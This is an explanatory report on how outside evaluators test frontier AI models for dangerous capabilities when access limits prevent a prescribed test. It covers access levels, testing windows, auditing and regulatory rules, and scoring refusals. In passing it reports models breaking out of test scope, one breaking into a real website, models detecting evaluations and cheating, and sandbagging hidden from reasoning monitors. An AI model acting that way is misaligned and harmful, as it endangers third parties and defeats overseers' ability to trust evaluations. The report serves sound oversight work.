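# How evaluators verify deployed AI models when a prescribed safety test cannot be run

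## What does a safety test require, and why can evaluators sometimes not run it?

AI safety evaluations test whether a model is able or inclined to do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks or helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Developers run them before releasing a model, and because developers have a commercial stake in the results, government institutes and independent testing organisations run them too. A prescribed test is a particular test that a law, code of practice, technical standard, contract or evaluation plan requires an evaluator to run.

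Outside evaluators do not usually have a copy of the model. The most capable commercial models run on the developer's servers, and evaluators send requests to them on the developer's terms. An access limit is a restriction on what evaluators may query, see, change or publish, or on how much time they have. Some access limits only slow a prescribed test down, but others make it impossible to run as written, and evaluators then have to decide whether another procedure can replace it.

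### What a prescribed test fixes

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network on which a model plays the attacker. The test measured whether a model could take control of a well-defended network in which the designers had planted no way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI ran three OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled: GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. Each model started on a machine with network access but no login credentials for the target, and received an objective with no further guidance. It succeeded if it recovered the password hash (a scrambled form of the password)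 of a specific administrator account. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The median for GPT-6 Astra was 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run at ten hours, it would have recorded at least half of the successes as failures. In the test environment, no human defenders watched the network, one of the Windows protections was off because it worked badly with the simulation software, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Changing any of these settings would slightly change what the test measures.

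A usable specification has to state the question, the model version, whether safeguards are on or off, the tools and surroundings, the sampling settings, the number of runs, the time allowed and the scoring rule. The number of runs matters because a language model picks each token partly at random, with the sampling settings controlling how much, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a full answer on the next. If a model gives a dangerous answer on 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one such answer in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 18% for ten attempts and 87% for a hundred.

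### A test of chemical and biological knowledge

Suppose an evaluator needs to find out whether a model knows enough chemistry and biology to give real help to someone building a weapon. The evaluation plan calls for repeatedly putting a set of expert-written questions to a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained to answer any request. The filters that scan prompts and answers must be off, and specialists mark the answers. But the evaluator has only the public interface, the same chat window or programming interface (API) that any customer can use.

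| Part of the test | What the plan requires | What the public interface offers |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model have the knowledge? | Does the deployed product hand it over? |
| Version | Helpful-only version of a named model | Version trained to refuse, which the developer may update |
| Safeguards | Filters off | Filters on, with no switch for the user |
| Tools | Those listed in the plan | Those in the product |
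| Sampling | Settings from the plan | Some control through an API, little in a chat window |
| Runs | Many per question | As many as the usage cap allows |
| Time | Enough to finish, before release if the plan says so | Only after release |
| Scoring | Specialists mark against a fixed scheme | The same |

When the evaluator has only the public model, the scoring is the only part of the test that can be done exactly as planned. The differences in model version and safeguards matter most, because the plan asks for a helpful-only model to separate what the model can do from what it is willing to do. When the public model refuses, the evaluator learns that a safeguard worked on that prompt, but not how the model would otherwise have answered.

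### Kinds and levels of access

Evaluators commonly distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can query the model and read its output. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internals or fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). White-box access gives them full access to the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing a prompt) and the gradients (how the output would change if the weights changed).

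These labels don't capture a distinction that matters for the chemistry and biology test. A tester who queries a helpful-only model with the filters off has black-box access, but a member of the public who queries the finished product also sees only the text going in and coming out. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They class helpful-only models and switchable filters as forms of black-box access before release, and put testers who have only the commercial product in a separate category, "no external access before deployment". They argue that these testers cannot evaluate reliably, because the product's guardrails can hide what the model can do and usage caps may keep the sample too small for statistical analysis.

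The three dimensions of their taxonomy are depth of access, information and time. Information is what the developer discloses about training data, the configuration of the deployed system, internal tests and safeguards. Disclosure about internal tests can range from an attestation (a formal statement by the developer that the evaluator has not checked) to full reports and transcripts. OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Charnock and colleagues use the three dimensions to define three access levels, each of which includes the one before it.

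| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; earlier training snapshots; helpful-only version; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model); topics left out of training; assertions about internal tests; description of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
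| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, control of sampling, token probabilities and filter responses | Adds tool configurations and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, custom training objectives and full access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that hang on the result |

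The chemistry and biology test needs no more model access than AL1 provides, although it looks demanding. An evaluator who has only the public interface has less access than the lowest level on the scale.

Charnock and colleagues tie the levels to the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which the Code does not define. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the Code's "best practice", AL2 to its "state of the art" and AL3 to its "more innovative" processes. They acknowledge that this is an interpretation, and it relies on what developers have made public about their arrangements. The paper is also inconsistent about how much time AL1 evaluators get. Its table lists at least 20 business days, but the text says they have too little time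 to repeat tests or design new ones. Charnock and colleagues know of no developer that has tried AL3's white-box access with external evaluators on a closed model.

More of one kind of access rarely makes up for a lack of another. For example, detailed documentation of the training data cannot replace a helpful-only model when the evaluators' only model refuses requests. The main exception is that access to token probabilities can partly make up for a lack of time, because evaluators then need fewer samples for the same precision.

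### Twenty business days and one week

Appendix 3.4 of the Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate amount of testing time for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Evaluators have often had much less. For example, Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, gives a longer list of testing periods. Miclchen compiled it with an AI model and spot-checked it, so the individual figures deserve some caution. It reports that AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had one week. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran its biology evaluations on two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which gave it eight days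 for tests much like the one in the example. One of the longer periods was METR's, which received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and worked on it for three weeks. Many developers disclose no duration, and the list may not be typical. All of these periods fall before August 2026, when the EU's powers to enforce its rules on such models were due to begin.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious vulnerabilities with tools they already have, but usually cannot build new tests, adapt old ones or repeat a failed run. This weakens elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, settings or fine-tuning, and weak elicitation makes a capable model look safe. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by miclchen, Apollo Research gave no formal assessment because it expected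 the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop.

A longer testing window delays the release and can also make the results less accurate for the released model. The developer may keep changing the model during those four weeks, so the evaluators may end up with careful results for a version that no customer ever uses.

### Where access limits come from

The source of an access limit determines who could lift it, and therefore whether the evaluator can negotiate for more access. The source also affects when an evaluator may depart from a prescribed test.

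Evaluators often cannot run a test because the developer declines to allow it. Testing before release depends mostly on developers' goodwill, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side", as Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too capable a hacking tool for general release and gave it to 12 US technology companies and some 40 other organisations. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* recounts that Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic. The German agency had not been able to test the model, although AISI already had.

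By May the European Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic and still had no access to its Mythos model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission's spokesman avoided the question of whether it had asked for access, but The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports him saying that it had tried for weeks. OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being asked. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes the spokesman as promising that, once the EU AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos if it needed it.

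Anthropic cited security as its reason for the restriction, and the concern is valid. A helpful-only model will assist a malicious evaluator as readily as an honest one, and Charnock and colleagues add that token probabilities can help an outsider reconstruct details of a model's design. They think legal and technical controls can contain most of this risk, for example by letting evaluators work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

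Another danger is that the model under test may act outside the test's limits. OpenAI (2026) described two such incidents in a notice of 4 August. AISI had been running a cyber evaluation with live internet access and the filters for hacking requests disabled. It found 19 events in which models from OpenAI and another laboratory went beyond the permitted scope, and it stopped the related evaluations. Two of the events involved GPT-5.6 Sol. At Irregular, a commercial testing firm, a misconfiguration connected a supposedly isolated exercise to the internet. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and an OpenAI model broke into the real website. Irregular paused the evaluations.

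In the same notice, OpenAI said it would review its approach to outside testing over the coming weeks, including how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, what monitoring it expects, and when a test has to stop. The notice contains no finished rules. The review would cover requests from evaluators who need a model with its filters off.

Governments can also block evaluators' access to a model. In June 2026 the United States temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had proposed in late May to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed on 1 July that ENISA did not yet have access. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's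 *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. It is unclear who made the decision. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* carries a Bloomberg report that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. In a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model. A few weeks earlier, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC's sources had claimed that the White House now approved the companies' lists of partners,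 though the White House called the process voluntary. Who decided matters to an evaluator because a developer that chooses to withhold a model may still agree to a narrower arrangement, whereas one following an official instruction has little to offer.

Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US authorities had examined them, according to a Politico report summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Britain regained access, and on 12 October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would continue testing models before release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* names Google's Gemini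 4 Argon among the models AISI was then evaluating. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that anyone who relies on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days and notes that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Most of the test windows in miclchen's list are shorter than 17 days.

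Cost and infrastructure are probably more common obstacles. Testers told Axios that they often share a single API connection with other testers, reach its usage cap and cannot finish a large evaluation before release. Cost can be an obstacle even when the model is freely available. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, and the safety question at their launch was whether an attacker could fine-tune them into a serious biological or cyber threat. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that answering this question took so much computing and labour that the company asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work.

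Non-disclosure agreements and agreed rules of engagement protect a developer's secrets, but they can also determine which tests an evaluator runs and which results it publishes. If a public account's terms of use forbid requests for help with weapons, an evaluator who sends the chemistry and biology questions through that account may lose it partway through the test.

Finally, evaluators may be unable to access the version named in the plan because the developer has replaced it. Charnock and colleagues list stable access to superseded models among the conditions for repeating results. Some models are also in use without the public having seen them. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the British prime minister about this on 29 November. According to Inc. Russia's summary, the institute warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release,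 that some may never be released, and that governments and independent researchers may therefore learn of their abilities late.

### Tests that run but no longer inform

Evaluators learn little from the scores on some prescribed tests, even when nothing limits their access and they complete every run on the right model with the right settings.

The simpler case is saturation, when every new model scores around 95% on a benchmark and the benchmark can no longer rank them. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, suggested to Axios that such scores may only mean that companies are training on the test. The Zero Energy range shows how fast saturation can happen. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The result still separated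 the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI presents it as a lower bound on what the newer models can do. But a stronger successor will presumably solve the range too, and its success rate will not show how much stronger it is.

Models' ability to recognize tests is harder to deal with. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to tell when they are in one. A model that knows it is being tested may behave differently once deployed, so a good score is weak evidence about the deployed product. Deeper access helps a little, because evaluators who can see a model's activations can look for signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Deeper access does not help with a saturated benchmark, which needs harder questions, and those can be expensive. A client asked the testing firm EquiStamp for a tougher version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark,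 built on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

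## When is an evaluator justified in departing from the prescribed test?

A departure is a decision not to follow a prescribed test as written. Rules for AI evaluations mention departures only in places, but financial auditors have a general rule about them. Auditors are in a similar position to AI evaluators because the company under audit holds most of the evidence.

### The auditing rule

Paragraph 23 of the International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200* lets an auditor depart from a requirement "in exceptional circumstances". The need to depart should arise only where the requirement is for a specific procedure that "would be ineffective in achieving the aim of the requirement". The auditor must then use other procedures to achieve the same aim.

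Under this rule, an AI evaluator could replace a saturated benchmark with harder questions if the plan uses the benchmark to find out whether a new model is more capable than the last one, because the aim is still the same.

The neighbouring paragraphs, 22 and 24, cover situations that are easy to confuse with a departure. Under paragraph 22, an auditor can disregard a conditional requirement when the condition is not met. If a plan calls for a helpful-only model "if one exists" and the developer never made one, an evaluator who tests something else is still following the plan. Under paragraph 24, an auditor who cannot achieve an objective at all has to consider whether to modify the opinion or withdraw from the audit.

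An evaluator who replaces the prescribed test needs to know whether the substitute achieves the original aim. If it achieves only part of that aim, the objective is still unmet, even if the substitute was well designed and every run finished.

### When the developer blocks the test

A refused test does not meet the condition in paragraph 23. In the chemistry and biology example, putting the questions to a helpful-only model with the filters off would measure what the plan is meant to measure, but the developer has not supplied the model. If evaluators treated a refusal as proof that a procedure was ineffective, developers could remove any test from the plan by refusing it.

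Auditors start from a stronger position. Under ISA 200, an audit rests on the premise that management has accepted a duty to provide all relevant information, anything further the auditor requests, and "unrestricted access to persons" within the company. *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200* (2022), issued by Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, contains the same duty. A company that withholds records is therefore breaking an agreement it made before the audit began.

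If management imposes a limit that will probably prevent a clean opinion, a companion standard, ISA 705, requires the auditor to ask management to remove it. If management refuses, the auditor tells the people who oversee management, usually the board, and assesses whether other procedures could supply enough evidence. If they can, the auditor does not have to modify the opinion because of the limit. Otherwise, the auditor gives a qualified opinion (one that holds except for a named gap) or, in more serious cases, withdraws or gives no opinion.

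The guidance in ISA 705 also distinguishes between the reasons evidence is missing. A fire may have destroyed the records, the company may have appointed the auditor too late to watch the annual stock count, or management may have kept the auditor out of the warehouse. The same evidence is missing each time, but a limit imposed by management can also affect the auditor's assessment of the risk of fraud.

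AI evaluators can follow the same steps, although they usually have less power to enforce their requests. If their contact at the developer refuses, they can write to the executive responsible for risk, and then to the board. They should also be careful about what they infer from a refusal. A developer may be hiding a bad result, but it may also be following a government instruction or protecting a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

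### Laboratory, nuclear and hiring rules

Clause 7.2.1.7 of ISO/IEC 17025:2017, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, lets a laboratory deviate from a method only if it has documented, technically justified and authorised the deviation and the customer has accepted it. The customer can agree in advance, in the contract. The clause applies whatever the reason for the deviation.

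Requiring the customer's approval works well when the customer wants an accurate answer. But a developer that hires an outside firm to test its model is the customer. Read literally, the ISO rule would let the company that withheld the helpful-only model approve the test done without it. For AI evaluations, the approval would have to come from whoever relies on the result, such as a regulator or a business that plans to use the model.

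The US nuclear regulator's rule 10 CFR 50.55a requires power plants to follow engineering codes, including codes for inspecting components. Paragraph (z), as it stood in 2025, allows an alternative only if the regulator authorises it before the operator uses it. The operator must show either that the alternative provides an acceptable level of quality and safety, or that following the code would cause hardship or unusual difficulty without a compensating increase in quality and safety.

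The hardship test is useful for judging developers' objections. A developer could plausibly argue that giving outsiders a helpful-only model creates a security risk. Under the nuclear rule, the developer would also have to show that testing the helpful-only model adds too little to safety to justify that risk, which is difficult when the public model refuses most of the questions.

New York City's rules for hiring software specify in advance what an auditor may substitute for the prescribed data. Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias. The city's rules call for historical data from real use of the tool, but the auditor may use test data if there is too little of it for a statistically significant audit. The published summary must then explain why the auditor used test data and describe where it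 came from.

The New York exception is for scarce data, so it does not directly permit an evaluator to depart from the prescribed test when a company has the data but withholds it. Another part of the rules does address withholding. An employer can rely on an audit based on other employers' data only if it has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool.

### What the EU Code of Practice allows

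The EU Code of Practice has rules on alternative methods and missing evaluators, but neither lets a developer refuse a test just because it would rather not give access. The Code is voluntary, and developers that do not sign it must show compliance with the AI Act in other ways, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties through "alternative adequate means".

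The Code's evaluation rules are in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute. The chapter's closest equivalent to the auditing rule is Measure 6.2, which allows a developer to replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective. The developer must justify the choice in its report to the EU's AI Office. But this measure covers protection against theft and sabotage, such as encrypting the model's weights, and the appendix on model evaluations has no matching clause. One of the Code's recitals does favour more efficient "alternative means" if the developer can demonstrate equal or better safety outcomes.

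The Code has less need for such a clause in evaluations because it rarely prescribes a particular test. It lists question sets, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and studies of how much a model helps people as examples developers can choose from. It does set a standard for the work. For instance, evaluators' elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve. An evaluation that stopped at the model's first refusal would not meet this standard if attackers knew how to get past refusals.

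The Code is more specific about access. Evaluation teams and independent external evaluators should receive, "as appropriate", the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. That qualifier gives developers some room to dispute how much access to give. Developers may also screen outsiders who would have access to unreleased weights, so an evaluator who rejects a reasonable background check is partly responsible for the resulting access limit.

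Signatories to the Code must use independent external evaluators before release unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. For that search, the Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify in its report why no external evaluator took part.

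This second exception is for a shortage of evaluators, so a developer that has found a qualified evaluator cannot use the exception to withhold the model. However, qualified evaluators must have suitable security and agree to protect confidential information. A developer could set confidentiality terms that few independent organisations would accept, and then report that it had found nobody. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence.

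Measure 3.5 applies after release, so it is more useful to the evaluator in the example. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for similarly safe models. They must publish criteria for choosing the evaluators. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as not creating a significant risk to public safety. An evaluator with only the public interface should therefore apply for this access before planning a substitute. The developer does not have to accept every applicant, but if it refuses one, it should at least refer to its published criteria.

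### The Commission's powers to demand access

Unlike outside evaluators, who can only ask, the European Commission can compel a developer to cooperate. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, it may request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. *Article 92* of the same text lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself and lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do it. The AI Office may do this when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU, in which case it does not first have to find the documents insufficient. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

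Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access can include the model's weights and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. The Commission may set minimum speeds and capacity, which would address the usage caps that stop many testers from finishing. It may also have the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing.

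An expert appointed under these rules could probably run the chemistry and biology test as planned. The regulation does not mention helpful-only models, but if the developer's own staff use one, employee-level access should include it. If the developer refused, that would be a reason to enforce the request before departing from the prescribed test.

The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA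 de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give to external evaluators. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine. By November the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen also said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about models that had escaped their test environments.

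The Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission's spokesperson said that it had so far only sent requests for information. An independent evaluator therefore cannot count on the Commission to obtain a model for them, at least not in time for a particular test.

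The Act treats high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, differently. For some of them, a notified body (an independent organisation that certifies products) checks whether the system meets the legal requirements. Under *Annex VII*, in the European Commission's April 2026 text, the notified body starts with the technical documentation and, where relevant, the training and test data. It may ask for more evidence or tests, and if the developer's tests are unsatisfactory, it must carry out adequate ones itself. It can access the trained model and its parameters only after "all other reasonable means" have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons for the request.

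A notified body that starts without the model is therefore following the prescribed order. This approach protects trade secrets and may suit a narrow system that can be assessed mostly from its documents and data. It would suit the chemistry and biology test less well, because documents cannot show how a model would answer when it stops refusing. Annex VII does not govern that test, and the rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

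### Five questions before departing

Taken together, these rules suggest five questions for an evaluator who cannot run a prescribed test:

1. What was the test meant to find out?
2. Why can the evaluator not run it?
3. What has the evaluator done to get access?
4. Can any available procedure answer the same question?
5. Who has to approve the change?

In the example, the test is meant to measure the model's capability. The evaluator should write this down before looking at substitutes, because it is easy to end up asking what the public product reveals instead.

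To establish the cause, the evaluator has to ask the developer whether a helpful-only version exists. If it does not, the evaluator can ask for the version with the fewest safeguards. If it exists but the developer will not share it, the evaluator needs to know whether the objection is about security, cost or an official instruction, because each calls for a different response. Running the test on the developer's premises might address a security concern, while using fewer questions might be enough to solve a cost problem.

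The request should name the model version, the filters to switch off, the number of queries and a date for the answer. If the developer has signed the Code, the evaluator can apply under Measure 3.5. If that fails, the evaluator can write to the board committee that oversees risk, and then to the AI Office, which according to Mätzler has launched a complaint tool. An evaluator with a week before release cannot do all of this, but can still ask on the first day for access and a longer testing window.

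The fourth question reveals a problem in the example. If the evaluator puts the expert questions to the public model, correct and detailed answers would show that it has the knowledge, but refusals would leave open whether it does. The evaluator is justified in running this substitute procedure because it might reveal a danger, but cannot treat it as equivalent to the original test. If the model refuses the questions, the evaluator has an unmet objective, which in auditing terms falls under paragraph 24.

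A client or regulator that prescribed the test should approve any departure before the evaluator starts, as clients do in laboratory testing and regulators do in the nuclear industry. The EU Code is weaker because it has no procedure for approving a changed evaluation beforehand. The AI Office receives the developer's report by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the developer provides an interim report and the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. By then, customers may already be using the model. If the evaluators wrote the plan, someone outside the testing team should approve the change, because the team may be under pressure to produce a result.

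### Does accepting a substitute reward refusal?

The main objection to substitute procedures is that they give developers a reason to refuse access. A developer that expects a bad result from the prescribed test can withhold the model, let evaluators run something weaker, and then tell customers that outsiders have tested it. Auditors face the same problem. ISA 210, the standard on engagement terms, addresses part of it by generally barring auditors from accepting an audit if management has already imposed a limit on their work that would make an opinion impossible.

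However, refusing all substitute tests may leave evaluators with no evidence. This is a serious concern when a developer can release the model anyway. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first.

The disagreement depends on how much weaker the substitute test is and how much more often developers refuse access when evaluators accept substitutes. Suppose that, among models with a dangerous ability, the prescribed test finds it with probability *d* and the substitute with a lower probability *q*. Under a strict policy of accepting no substitutes, a share *s* of developers refuse access. Under a flexible policy, a share *r* refuse and take the substitute instead. The chance of finding the danger is *d*(1 − *s*) under the strict policy and *d*(1 − *r*) + *qr* under the flexible one. The flexible policy finds more dangerous models if *r*/*s* is less than *d*/(*d*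 − *q*).

In an invented example, the prescribed test catches 90% of dangerous models, the substitute catches 40%, and 20% of developers refuse the prescribed test under the strict policy. Accepting substitutes then catches more dangerous models unless refusals rise above 36%. If the substitute catches only 10%, that limit falls to 22.5%, so even a small rise in refusals makes accepting substitutes the worse policy. The incentive objection is therefore strongest against weak substitutes, such as asking a well-guarded public model questions that it will mostly refuse to answer.

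The calculation assumes that refusing has no other consequences for the developer. A strict policy would look much better if developers could not release a model without the prescribed test. The EU has limited power to block releases. Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market in urgent cases, if there is a risk of serious damage and a first look at the evidence suggests that the developer has broken the Act.

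Evaluators without legal powers can still use scoring to make refusals less useful to developers. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done what it declined to do. If outside evaluators applied the same rule to the chemistry and biology questions, a developer would gain nothing by offering only a version that refuses. However, a model with no dangerous knowledge would also score as highly capable if it refused every question, and its developer would need to provide a less guarded version to show that the score was wrong.

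## What can be learned by querying the deployed model?

When evaluators cannot run the prescribed test, most can still put the test questions to the public model. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), third-party evaluators have typically tested models through an API, sometimes with a helpful-only version. An evaluator with only the public interface can use the same method, but the public model, unlike a helpful-only version, will refuse some of the questions, which changes both the procedure and the meaning of the score.

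### Adapting the test to the public interface

*Best Practice*, a guide to automated testing from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), describes much of the procedure. It covers capability tests but not safeguard tests, so evaluators have to add their own rules for refusals.

Evaluators start by fixing the model version and the settings. If the developer offers both an API and a chat window, the API is usually better. They should record the exact model name, the provider, the dates, the tools and the sampling settings. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove randomness, partly because of how the provider batches requests. A model can also perform worse through one provider than another, so the network advises comparing a few early results with published scores. This can reveal a badly configured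 service, but evaluators need other methods to prove which model is behind an interface.

Next, evaluators divide the questions into three groups with no overlap. They use two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, roughly 70–80% to tune the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result. If they tuned and reported on the same questions, they would probably overstate the model's ability, because some of the improvement would come from quirks of those questions. If a test has only 100 expert questions, about 25 would count towards the result, and a score of 50% on those would have a 95% margin of error of about 20 points either way. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions in each group matters more.

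Evaluators vary the wording, answer format and reasoning effort on the tuning questions. Reasoning effort is how much the model works through a problem before answering, and raising it generally improves answers but costs more. Evaluators should record every change and its effect, including changes they abandoned. They should also record any attempt to get around the safeguards, because the resulting score measures how the product performs under attack rather than in normal use.

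They then run each reporting question several times and combine the results by a rule they chose beforehand. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one run out of five. It scores 20% if the rule averages the runs, but it passes if the rule requires only one success. The right rule depends on the threat. Repeated attempts help an expert who can recognise a correct answer, but a beginner may not be able to tell which of the five answers is right.

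Evaluators also have to distinguish refusals from failures. The AI judge in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) is instructed to count a safety warning without the requested content as a refusal, and a warning followed by the content as compliance. A partial answer counts as compliance if it includes harmful details. A knowledge test needs more categories, such as wrong answers, answers blocked by a filter, and technical errors. Vague answers are the hardest to classify because the model may not know the answer or may be withholding it, so specialists should be free to mark them as unclear. If an AI model classifies the answers, people should check a sample of its decisions.

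Finally, evaluators read transcripts, especially of failed runs and odd results. They may find that the model misread the instructions, looked up the answers online or suspected it was being tested. The model's written reasoning helps if the interface shows it, but that reasoning can be false. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues (2025), who found that 16–36% of the time, advanced models could hide deliberate underperformance from a monitor that read their reasoning.

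### How much refusals hide

All of these steps measure the model with its safeguards on, so the more questions it refuses, the further its score could be from what the chemistry and biology test is meant to measure.

Suppose the evaluator has a large bank of questions and keeps 100 of them for the reported result. The public model refuses 60 and answers 40, of which 30 are correct. Without an assumption about the refused questions, the evaluator can conclude only that the model's underlying ability is between 30%, if it would have got them all wrong, and 90%, if it would have got them all right.

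More generally, if a model answers a share *c* of the questions correctly and refuses a share *r*, its underlying ability is between *c* and *c* + *r*. Asking more questions does not narrow this range. With 1,000 questions and the same refusal rate, the evaluator would know the two ends more precisely, but they would still be 60 points apart.

The model got 75% of the answered questions right, but its score on the full set could be lower because the refused questions may be harder. Safeguards are supposed to stop the most dangerous requests, which may need more specialised knowledge. OpenAI's rule of counting refusals as successes would give 90%, while counting them as failures would give 30%.

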